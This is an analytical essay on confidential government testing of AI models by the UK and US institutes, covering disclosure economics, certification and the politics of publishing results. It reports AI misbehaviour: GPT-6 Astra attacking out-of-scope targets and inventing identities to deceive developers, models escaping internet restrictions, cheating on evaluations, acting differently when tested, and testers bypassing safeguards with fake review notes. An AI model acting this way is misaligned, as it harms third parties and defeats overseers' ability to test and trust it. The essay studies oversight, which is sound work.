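Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that could hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say as little as he likes, but cannot lie. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best to state the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can hide facts about a product but not misreport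 them. The buyer's best policy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

In the example, suppose everybody knows that the institute tests every model and publishes only clean results. The 220 models with bad results are then exactly the ones without a published result. An outsider who sees no result for a model can put its risk at 63.6%, the same as if the institute had published the bad result, and misses only the details.

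However, the argument works only if buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom states that the buyer must be able to detect that the seller is withholding something, and that communication must cost nothing. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why company managers keep quiet about information that would move the share price. In one, investors don't know whether the manager has any information to disclose, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

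Suppose that the institute tests only 60% of models, that outsiders cannot tell which, and that it still publishes only clean results. Out of 1,000 models, 468 have a published clean result and 532 have no published result. The second group contains 400 untested models, of which 80 are flawed, and 132 models with bad results, of which 84 are flawed. A model with no published result therefore has a 30.8% chance of being flawed (164 out of 532). Silence is still a bad sign, but the risk is only about half the 64% for a model known to have failed. This hurts the developers of untested models, whose models look riskier than they are, since their actual risk is 20%.

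How much an outsider can infer from silence depends heavily on the share of models tested. If the institute tests 30% of models, an outsider who sees no result should put the risk at about 24%, a change few people would notice. At 90%, the figure is 49%. If the outsider knows that a particular model was tested, it rises to 63.6%. Confirmation that a model was tested is therefore uninformative when the institute never publishes results, but can count heavily against the model when it publishes only the good ones. A government that declines to say which models it has tested, as Narayan did in January 2026, preserves the ambiguity, intentionally or not.

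Outsiders sometimes learn later that someone withheld information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed Dye's idea and described one way this happens. Investors learn some bad news independently, and managers then release information they evidently already had, showing that things are not as bad as feared. An institute would be in the same position if a newspaper exposed a flaw in a model and officials promptly produced an old test showing that the flaw was limited.

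Silence is evidence about a model's risk only if the decision to publish depends on the result. If the institute published half of its results at random, silence would leave the risk at 20%. Selective publication can also make silence reassuring. If the institute tested 60% of models and published only the bad results, silence would lower the risk to about 13.4%. This kind of selection is plausible. Several of AISI's posts on named models in 2026 reported unusual hacking ability, which makes news and helps companies prepare, and an institute has less reason to write up a model that did nothing remarkable. Silence from AISI about a model's hacking skills might therefore be mildly good news, though outsiders can't tell how much it lowers the risk.

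The theory also assumes that one party knows the result and wants to look good. After a confidential test, both the institute and the developer know the result, and their interests differ. Publication also has drawbacks, including the risk of revealing hazards and trade secrets, which institutes give as reasons for confidentiality. These drawbacks are a second innocent explanation for silence. Finally, the theory describes what a careful reasoner should conclude from silence, but most people don't wonder why a government website has no entry for an AI model.

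### Repairs that outsiders cannot see

Testing can change the models as well as what people believe about them. Suppose the institute tests all 1,000 models, finds 140 flaws, and reports them only to the developers. If the developers fix half of those flaws, the number of flawed models falls from 200 to 130, and the actual risk falls from 20% to 13%.

This is a real benefit, but outsiders can't work out the 13% without knowing the detection rate and the repair rate. The remaining risk is 20% × (1 − detection rate × repair rate), which here is 20% × (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) = 13%. If outsiders know only the detection rate, the answer could be anywhere from 20%, if developers ignore every warning, down to 6%, if they fix every flaw the test finds. If they know neither rate, it could be anywhere from 20% down to zero. A sensible person would guess that developers fix some of the flaws they hear about,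 and would worry slightly less. A minister who wanted people to worry less by a definite amount would have to give them both rates, but would not have to name any models.

Keeping repairs secret can also hurt developers. If the institute published its bad results but nobody announced the repairs, readers would put the chance that each of those 220 models is flawed at 63.6%. After the repairs, only 70 of them, or 31.8%, are still flawed.

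The 20% itself may also change with testing, because a developer who expects buyers to learn about quality has more reason to build it in. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) models a market with a certifier and finds that the certifier's presence strengthens the seller's incentive to supply good products, though quality still falls short of the level sellers would choose if buyers knew everything. In the model, the incentive comes from what buyers learn, so a fully private test would lose much of this effect. A developer might still build more carefully to avoid an awkward conversation with government experts.

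### Why a certifier might reveal very little

An institute can publish a coarse result, such as a statement that the model met some standard, instead of a full result or nothing. Economists have studied certifiers that do this, and their findings are not very encouraging for the public.

Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) models a certifier that learns the true quality of products and decides how much to tell buyers. Under a range of conditions, a certifier with no competitors profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard. It can capture a large share of the gains from trade while telling buyers almost nothing. Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

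Readers learn little from a certificate with a low standard. Suppose an institute knew the exact condition of every model but withheld its certificate only from the worst 50 of the 200 flawed ones. Of the 950 certified models, 150 would be flawed, a risk of 15.8%. The certificate would be truthful, but the public would learn less from it than from the fallible test in the original example.

Many real labels are coarse. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers that issue pass-or-fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential. The American government runs two energy labels that differ in how much detail they give. Energy Star is voluntary and shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use. EnergyGuide is compulsory for large appliances and gives the expected consumption and cost. The difference may have to do with consent, since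 the maker of a mediocre fridge will willingly apply for a label that puts it in the same class as the best one, but not for a label that shows how much energy it uses.

Lizzeri's explanation doesn't transfer directly to the state institutes, because his certifier seeks profit, while taxpayers fund the institutes and AISI refuses to certify models at all. The problem of consent does transfer, because AISI and CAISI both need developers to volunteer, and precise public grades would deter any developer that expected a poor one. Competition seems unlikely to help much, because the institutes in the international network cooperate with one another and private testers also depend on developers for access. An institute might even inform the public better with coarse grades that every developer accepts than with exact grades that half of them avoid. This is a reasonable case for modest disclosure,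 but only if the standard is high enough for the grades to be informative.

### How the choice of test can persuade

An institute that published every result in full could still influence the public by choosing which tests to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) asks whether a person can gain from choosing what evidence to collect when the audience is rational and knows that person's motives.

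Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions regardless of guilt. Three in ten defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without an investigation she acquits everyone, and with a perfect one she convicts 30%. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. This incriminates 60% of defendants, exactly half of them guilty, so the judge convicts all of them. She does this knowing that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions. The investigation is useless to her, because she reaches the right verdict in 70% of cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

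The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw, that the public will accept a model only if the risk of such a flaw is at most 10%, and that whoever chooses the test wants the public to accept as many models as possible. Without a test the risk is 20%, so the public accepts none. With a perfect test, it accepts the 800 sound models. A more lenient test can win acceptance for more by passing all the sound models and some of the flawed ones. If x is the share of flawed models that pass, the risk among models that pass is 0.2x / (0.8 + 0.2x). This equals 0.1 when x = 0.08/0.18, or about 44%. About 889 models then pass, of which 89 are flawed.

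Nobody has lied to the public, which knows how lenient the test is and correctly concludes that a model that passes has a 10% chance of being flawed. That is the most risk people will accept. The test reduces the risk only to that limit, and the public accepts 89 flawed models that a perfect test would have rejected.

A more demanding public would get a better test. If people accepted only a 5% risk, the test could pass no more than 21% of flawed models. If they already accepted a 20% risk, someone who cared only about public acceptance would have no reason to test. Scepticism therefore benefits the public, even if a government treats it as an obstacle to adoption.

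The calculation assumes that the audience can see which test the persuader chose and that he cannot hide or distort the result. Confidential AI testing often meets neither condition. An outsider who reads that a model passed may not know how long the testers had or how much computing they used, and could easily mistake a lenient test for a strict one. The public would then accept more risk than it meant to, which cannot happen to Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge.

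There is no sign that AISI or CAISI chooses tests to make models look good, and their researchers have good professional reasons to look for flaws. According to AISI's early essay, staff write and approve the methods, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before they receive the model, which makes it harder to pick a convenient test after seeing how the model behaves. This would help outsiders more if they could read the plan.

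A test can become lenient without anyone intending it. In the same essay, AISI described automated tests that take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and admitted that their accuracy was low. The most thorough tests, which use outside experts and sometimes human volunteers, could take several weeks. AISI did not yet know how often the quick tests missed something that the slow ones would have caught. A developer that supplies its model ten days before release may therefore leave too little time for the most thorough tests, perhaps only because its engineers were running late.

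### What a clean result leaves open

The example assumes the test catches 70% of serious flaws. Nobody has published such a figure for a real institute, and the true rate may be far lower for some kinds of flaw.

A model that fails a task may still be capable of it, as AISI's own caveats imply. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it during a test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently supplied bomb-making instructions if the user asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. Testers can hardly be blamed for not trying Morse code, but the public has many more people and much more time to try such things. The document concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful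 capability or behaviour".

Software tools that users add later can make a large difference to a model's performance. The AI Security Institute reported that, on one set of programming problems in late 2024, the best software from outside developers raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with only basic software. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating every score as a lower bound and leaving a margin for safety. This is good advice, though it leaves the size of the margin open.

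*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Luca Righetti's opposing view that a model that fails a test of dangerous capability is probably safe with respect to that danger, but one that succeeds is not necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon.

Both views can be right, depending on how hard the test is compared with the real crime. Testers seldom measure the crime itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that they cannot directly test whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, but they can give the model a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. If the model fails an exam that is much easier than building the weapon, and the testers tried properly to get its best performance, people have good reason to feel reassured.

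The leading models no longer fail the easy tests. In AISI's tests, they overtook people with doctorates on open-ended biology questions in 2024, and by late 2025 they exceeded the experts' score by up to 60%. Righetti's kind of reassurance is therefore becoming harder to get in biology. Testers have to use harder tasks that more closely resemble the real danger, and a failure at a hard task is easier to explain away as bad luck or poor prompting.

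Miotti and Wasil, also cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, want to shift the burden of proof to developers, who would supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries do. The public would then not need to infer safety from tests that failed to find danger. But research on what such evidence would look like is still at an early stage, so for now the public mostly has to rely on those tests.

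Test results also cover only some of the dangers. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly even between different kinds of hacking, so a low score on one kind is weak evidence of a low score on another. Tests of a finished model also miss dangers that depend on how the developer runs its own systems. Charnock and colleagues note that most outside evaluators have worked through an external interface, without seeing the developer's internal operations. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even a flawless test of those models' capabilities would not have shown whether OpenAI's restrictions worked.

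In the invented example, if half of all serious flaws lie in areas that the institute doesn't test, the overall detection rate falls from 70% to 35%. A clean result then lowers the risk only to about 15.3%, instead of 7.7%. A reader who knows which areas the tests covered can roughly adjust for this gap.

Models that behave differently when they recognise a test are harder to allow for. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats testing as a game between an evaluator and an AI system that may act as if it had aims of its own. The system scores a point if it takes its preferred action after deployment, and nothing if the developer never deploys it. If it can tell a test from real use, its best strategy is to behave well in the test and take its preferred action afterwards. A well-designed test prevents this by looking exactly like real use, so any policy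 of misbehaving would also show up in the test.

Citing earlier research, Rost (2026) writes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. AISI's evidence from 2025 is more reassuring on a narrower point. AISI found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when testers told them to, but it had seen no model do so spontaneously. Both findings can be true, since a model might act more politely or cautiously under observation without hiding what it can do. AISI's finding also covers only models released up to October 2025, and the field changes a lot in a year.

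If recognition halved the detection rate, a clean result would again leave the risk at about 15.3%. Unlike with a gap in coverage, the testers may not know this has happened, because a flawed model that behaves well throughout the test produces the same results as a sound one. Rost concludes that transparency is then no longer the right remedy, and that even full access to a model's internal parameters and training records would not solve the problem. That seems too pessimistic here. Testers can compare how a model behaves in obviously artificial tests and in tests copied from real use, and publish the difference. If it were large, outsiders would know to discount the clean results.

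## The charge that testing lends legitimacy to releases, and the replies

Some critics believe that confidential testing benefits developers more than the public. They point out that AISI and CAISI cannot stop a release and that outsiders see only part of what the testers find. Developers and ministers still mention the testing when they discuss a new model, and people who hear about it assume that the government has approved the product. The developer then gets some of the benefits of a licence without having to pass the tests.

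In *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*, an article for the technology site TechRadar, Schwartz wrote that a government "stamp of approval would certainly help on the trust front" and that OpenAI would not want its competitors to get one first. He also thought outside testing could make the products more secure.

Much of the critics' argument is true. Nobody disputes that the institutes cannot block a release or that they keep many findings private. Ministers also cite the testing. In DSIT's December 2025 press release, Narayan said the government worked with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". In October 2026, according to The Indian Express, he said AISI's evaluations would "help keep people safe".

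Only surveys or experiments can show whether people hear such statements as approval. The critics also assume, usually without saying so, that a developer without official approval would meet more resistance from customers or legislators. That is even harder to test, because nobody can observe the same release with and without official testing.

### Procedures for show

The argument is much older than AI testing. In a 1977 article, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal procedures, even when they don't seem to help with the work, to win support from outsiders who expect any proper organisation to have them. If a procedure gets in the way, the organisation can keep it for show and do the real work separately, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. A thorough inspection would expose the gap, so such organisations prefer largely ceremonial inspections.

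A developer that behaved like this would welcome official testers, thank them in the system card, and release the same model on the same day as it would have without them. Outsiders can check at least some of this.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made a related argument about Britain in *The Audit Society* (1997). He described the rapid growth of auditing in companies, hospitals and universities, and argued that auditors often check whether an organisation has a system for monitoring its own quality but seldom check the quality itself. In his view, audits reassure people more reliably than they inform them. When an audit misses a scandal, people usually call for more auditing.

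Unlike Power's auditors, AISI's staff attack the models themselves instead of reading the developer's paperwork. Power's point about failure may fit the government better. Ministers promised AISI more money in October 2026, after AI agents had broken out of several tests that summer. Power would have predicted this response, though it may also have been the right one.

More recent writers call it audit-washing when a company uses a weak or narrow audit to appear accountable. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned about it in a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, arguing that auditing algorithms without agreed standards could give false assurance. In a well-known case from 2021, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, overstated what an outside audit had covered. It announced that the audit had found its assessments to work as advertised on fairness, but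 critics noted that the auditors had examined only one use of the software.

### What the critics of AISI have argued

The Ada Lovelace Institute was an early critic of the British arrangement. In *Under the radar?*, a 2024 study drawing on expert interviews, it concluded that testing a model cannot by itself show that products built on it are safe for their users. It also objected that AISI could examine only what developers agreed to hand over and had no power to act on a bad result. It wanted legislation to change this.

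Its position had changed little by October 2026, when Polo complained that ministers were placing no obligation on developers. According to ITPro, she added that even a duty to report incidents was only under consideration, and that it might apply to operators of essential services that suffer an attack rather than to AI companies. She is criticising the lack of a law, and someone could accept all of this and still think that AISI's researchers do good work.

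Rost offers the most systematic assessment. He compares six arrangements that govern AI or have been proposed as models for doing so, and rates each on the same six questions, using a four-point scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing. The questions, drawn from political theory, include whether those in charge justify their decisions in terms that affected people could reasonably accept (legitimacy), whether an independent forum can demand explanations and impose consequences (accountability), and whether anyone outside has the authority to correct or halt an AI system, which he calls corrigibility. One of the three cases most relevant here is the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medicines and medical devices, on devices that use AI.

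| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Power to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Adequate | Strong | Strong |
| AISI | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained |

Rost rates AISI's legitimacy as strained because ministers created it without legislation, changed its mandate twice in 15 months and removed bias from its scope. He rates its power to correct as failing because it cannot compel disclosure, require changes or block a release.

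Rost made all 36 ratings himself, using a framework he devised. He notes that most comparisons of this kind have a single analyst, that another analyst might disagree on borderline cases, and that his results are hypotheses for other raters to check. Large projects such as V-Dem, which measures democracy around the world, use many expert raters and model their disagreements statistically.

In the last column of the table, developers' voluntary commitments score better than AISI on the power to correct. A second rater might have questioned this, because Rost's question is about external mechanisms, and he finds that no institution can compel a leading developer to modify, delay or withdraw a model. He credits the developers with correcting themselves, but concedes that a reviewer could reasonably rate them as failing too.

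The ratings also support the critics less than they might seem to. "Failing" restates, in terms of political theory, the well-known fact that AISI has no legal powers. Rost also uses "legitimacy" to mean justification to the people affected, whereas the critics are worried about AISI's public standing, on which he has no data. They fear that an institute could have high public standing despite a weak claim to authority.

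His most practical observation is that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses to provide a model before release. When Anthropic later withheld Mythos 5.1, the public learned of it from the Financial Times.

### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 9 September, as ministers faced questions about Mythos 5.1, a Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AISI had tested Astra "only last week" and "before public release", as quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The spokesperson did not say what AISI had found. On 28 September AISI reported in a post that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations. This sequence could give the impression that the government publicised the test while withholding a bad result.

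That conclusion would be wrong, because the main findings were already public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, has a section on AISI's tests. The change log lists several later revisions to the card, but none that added these results.

The test concerned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the network, so Astra could not reach any real system. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. Its methods included inventing identities to deceive software developers and making useful contributions to a project so that the developers would later accept its malicious code. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly,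 Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. AISI found no instance of Astra sabotaging safety research.

The post of 28 September also compared Astra with earlier models. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra's rate is well above the 12% implied by the system card. AISI had probably changed the test or how it counted, since OpenAI had said that follow-up experiments were under way.

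The comparison matters because OpenAI had claimed the opposite at launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary for people who would not read the full card, described Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". It left out AISI's findings, and the section on AISI in the full card gives no figures for Sol. For 25 days, a careful reader could learn that Astra sometimes attacked forbidden targets, but not that it did so more than four times as often as its predecessor, Sol, in AISI's test.

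OpenAI's claim may still be true of ordinary work. When the company simulated about 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. A model could behave better than its predecessor in everyday programming and worse in a frustrating hacking exercise. The software security company Socket takes roughly this view in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, arguing that the evidence supports better behaviour in the settings OpenAI tested but does not establish that Astra will respect limits everywhere. AISI said the main limitation of its results was that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and may have attacked partly for that reason.

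The spokesperson's answer was still slightly misleading. It responded to a report that AISI had not tested one company's model by saying that AISI had tested another's. The same statement credited AISI with working with industry "to make models safer", so someone who heard only this would naturally assume that the Astra test had gone well. The critics are right that officials cite a test without its result, but in this case the result was publicly available in a long technical document.

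### How system cards describe government tests

Some system cards report what government testers found, and others report only that they tested the model. OpenAI's card for o1, from December 2024, stated that the British and American institutes had evaluated a version of the model and that the results were not included. The institutes published their findings in a joint report about two weeks later. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, named both institutes and the areas they had covered, such as cyber and biological risks, without giving their findings.

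OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, mixed the two approaches in a single passage. It said that both institutes had evaluated the model's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities but gave no results, so readers learned almost nothing from that statement. It was much more informative about the safeguards, reporting that AISI had found several ways around the model's own refusals, including one that also defeated every other layer of protection and that OpenAI was still fixing.

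The Astra card goes further, with numbers, examples and a paragraph on limitations. OpenAI also cites AISI evaluations suggesting that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra can do much longer tasks than earlier models could, perhaps ten times as long. This finding is unwelcome for OpenAI, which monitors its models partly by reading that reasoning.

OpenAI discloses more about the conditions of a private tester's work than about AISI's. The card states that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days in total, and that Apollo considered its evidence limited partly for this reason. The section on AISI gives no dates. If the Cabinet Office spokesperson's "only last week" was literally true, AISI had at most a few days before the release on Thursday 3 September, but the spokesperson may have been speaking loosely.

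Four cards from two companies are too few to establish a trend, though the later OpenAI cards contain more results. As the argument about likelihood ratios implies, a bare mention of testing gives readers no reason to worry less about the model, but it can still make the company look responsible. The critics' case is therefore strongest against cards that only mention testing, and much weaker against a card that describes how the model invented false identities to deceive programmers.

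### The replies

Defenders of the institutes answer that private findings lead to fixes. In August 2024, when the American institute signed its first agreements, NIST said the institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on potential safety improvements. A little over a year later, both companies described the results.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) has the clearest example. CAISI's researchers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first believed that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the agent's computer session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the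 flaws within one business day. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of these reports led to changes.

Anthropic published a similar account on the same day. Government testers had defeated early versions of its safeguards, for instance by adding notes that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed the request. They also developed a general method of disguising harmful exchanges to bypass the safeguards, and Anthropic responded by restructuring the system instead of blocking that one method. NIST described the changes at both companies as "concrete security improvements".

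These are specific claims about embarrassing flaws, and there is little reason to doubt them. But the repairs came later than Narayan's phrase about fixing vulnerabilities "before they are widely used" suggests. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but it attacked the version OpenAI had already released.

Another reply is that the institutes have never claimed to certify anything. AISI's disclaimer supports this and clears its researchers of making false claims, but most people never see it. They are more likely to see a headline such as Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, on an article about the first Trends Report. The headline is accurate, and the article also covers AISI's less reassuring findings about bypasses, but someone skimming the news would miss them. If an institute knows that ministers and journalists will treat its work as a form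 of approval, a disclaimer on its own website is only a partial answer.

The strongest reply is that without the institutes, governments would have to rely on what developers told them. The Astra case supports this reply, because OpenAI's evidence showed a model that was better at respecting limits, while AISI found an important setting in which it was worse. Rost's ratings also support it, since he rates AISI's accountability as adequate and the accountability of developers' voluntary commitments as failing.

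Independent results can also reach ministers quickly. In late 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI designed as its hardest hacking test. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, received the results before he said publicly that it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*, a Turkish report. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, used the same results to warn organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date.

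All this is a good argument for having a state testing institute, but not for ministers mentioning the institute whenever somebody asks whether AI is safe. A government could learn everything AISI knows and act on it without telling the public anything about a model until the government was ready to publish the result.

Developers want official testing. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead the evaluation of the most advanced systems, with a stronger CAISI, as part of a single national regime. Critics will see this as a bid for Washington's approval and fewer state laws to follow, while defenders will see it as a company accepting scrutiny. Both views explain the proposal, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

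### Delays, repairs and unwelcome results

If testing works as its defenders claim, outsiders should see at least a few delayed releases, some repairs to products and some published results that developers would have preferred to keep private. Testing done mainly for show would produce none of these.

The evidence on delays favours the critics. No developer seems to have publicly attributed a delay to a finding by AISI or CAISI. OpenAI released GPT-5 while it was still fixing a weakness that AISI had found. It also put GPT-6.2 Astra on general sale two weeks before AISI reported that the model had broken into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. AISI had tested a pre-release version, but it is unclear whether the testing had finished by the launch.

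This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company that postponed a launch by ten days to fix a flaw would probably not announce it. A finding can also change the terms of a release without changing its date. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI told reporters that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards against helping with high-risk cyber tasks and required extra vetting for broader access. But nobody has said whether AISI's work contributed to those decisions.

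The disputes over access in September 2026 are a problem for the critics' argument. If British testing were valuable mainly as a seal of approval, developers should have been reluctant to release models without it. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement, and nothing in ITPro's reporting on the models of 22 September suggests that either company waited for AISI. One government's involvement may be enough to reassure customers, or customers may never have cared much about official testing.

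The defenders have the better evidence on repairs. Decoupling, as Meyer and Rowan describe it, would leave the product unchanged, but here engineers fixed flaws within a day and rebuilt a safeguard system because of what government testers told them. Still, the companies chose which repairs to describe. OpenAI wrote that some of AISI's reports had led to changes but did not explain what happened to the rest. A developer could fix the easy flaws, leave the hard ones and still publish a true and flattering account of its cooperation.

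AISI has published more unwelcome results than the critics would have predicted. One of its posts is titled "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations". In July 2026, AISI reported cheating rates for individual models in its cyber evaluations, including 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). It has also disclosed serious misbehaviour during its own tests, and OpenAI published an account that included the two unsanctioned actions AISI attributed to Sol.

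AISI was similarly frank about the flaws in its Zero Energy results. It had expected the network to defeat every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI admitted in its technical report that a misconfigured router had let the models fake connections from inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than it intended. An institute that tested only for show would have no reason to draw attention to that mistake. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other caveats, including that AISI had switched off an important Windows protection for technical reasons.

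However, some alarming results can help the developer. GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into the network in about 15 hours at a cost of $168, which is bad news for anyone who runs a company network but good advertising for a company that sells AI to engineers. Evidence that a company's own safeguards are weak would hurt it more, and AISI's Trends Report mostly pools such evidence without naming the company. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests without the models' safeguards, so the tests could not show whether the safeguards on the public version would stop a criminal. OpenAI says those safeguards reduce the risk of misuse, but its statement is not independent evidence.

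The topics AISI publishes on also matter. From January to late October 2026, its posts about named commercial models were mostly about hacking and misbehaviour, and none of their titles mentioned a biological result. The danger of publishing biological findings may fully explain this, but the public cannot tell whether it does.

The critics' case is stronger against CAISI, because its recent public assessments have covered Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Americans can therefore read official criticism of foreign models, but about the American models they use, they mostly learn only that CAISI has an agreement with the developer.

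## Who decides what an institute may publish

No statute requires AISI or CAISI to publish its findings, and none protects either body if it publishes something its government dislikes. Their agreements with developers don't fill this gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 appeared in 2024 because officials chose to publish them, and later officials in Washington chose differently.

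### How CAISI stopped publishing

In April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's new director to resign days after he started. He had worked at Anthropic, and some officials thought the decision stemmed from the administration's feud with that company, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His replacement resigned after a few months. CAISI has had no permanent director since, and the head of NIST fills in.

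The White House gained a formal say in running the centre at about the same time. Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage CAISI jointly with him, CNA reported, citing The Information.

In May CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials then told it to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. Removing an announcement makes it harder for the public to learn that an agreement exists, though it doesn't cancel the agreement.

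President Trump signed that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It creates a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer select together. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

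The order does not mention CAISI. The officials who designed the process had to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but the NSA makes the decision about each model. The order allows officials to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" but does not provide for publishing them.

About a week later the Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. The centre kept testing models internally. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The report relies on unnamed sources. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston responded only in general terms, saying the whole administration was working closely together.

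Later events support the report. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press article that ABC News carried on 8 November, says Congress began asking in August why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its findings. The Associated Press found that the centre had still not resumed. The halt was not quite total, since a joint assessment from July placed the Chinese model Kimi K3 behind its American rivals, a result that seems very unlikely to trouble the White House.

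The length of the halt is harder to explain than its beginning. A government that is rearranging who tests what might reasonably want a pause of a few weeks. The order allowed 60 days to design the new process, and the administration said it had met the 1 August deadline. "Implementation" could continue past that date, but by November the pause had lasted about five months, and no official had publicly said when it would end.

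The Associated Press also reported on 8 November that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. This is thin evidence on its own, but it fits the October plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where, according to CNA, they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. If the plan went ahead, the official who reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing would help supervise its senior staff.

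### The administration's case

The administration's main argument for classifying the benchmark is national security. A foreign government that had seen the American test would know which attacks it could detect, and could train its own models or hackers on the rest. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts this argument, although she criticises almost everything else about the arrangement. The NSA also knows far more about real attacks than a small civilian office could, so it may well produce better tests.

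A White House official also made an administrative argument, telling The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. CAISI probably did need someone to take charge, since it had lost two directors within months, but the White House had removed one of them.

Some people argue that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, according to the Associated Press. CAISI needs money, and a president is more likely to fund an office he hears from. Britain's AISI also moved closer to the head of its government in 2026, and few people would see a sinister motive in that.

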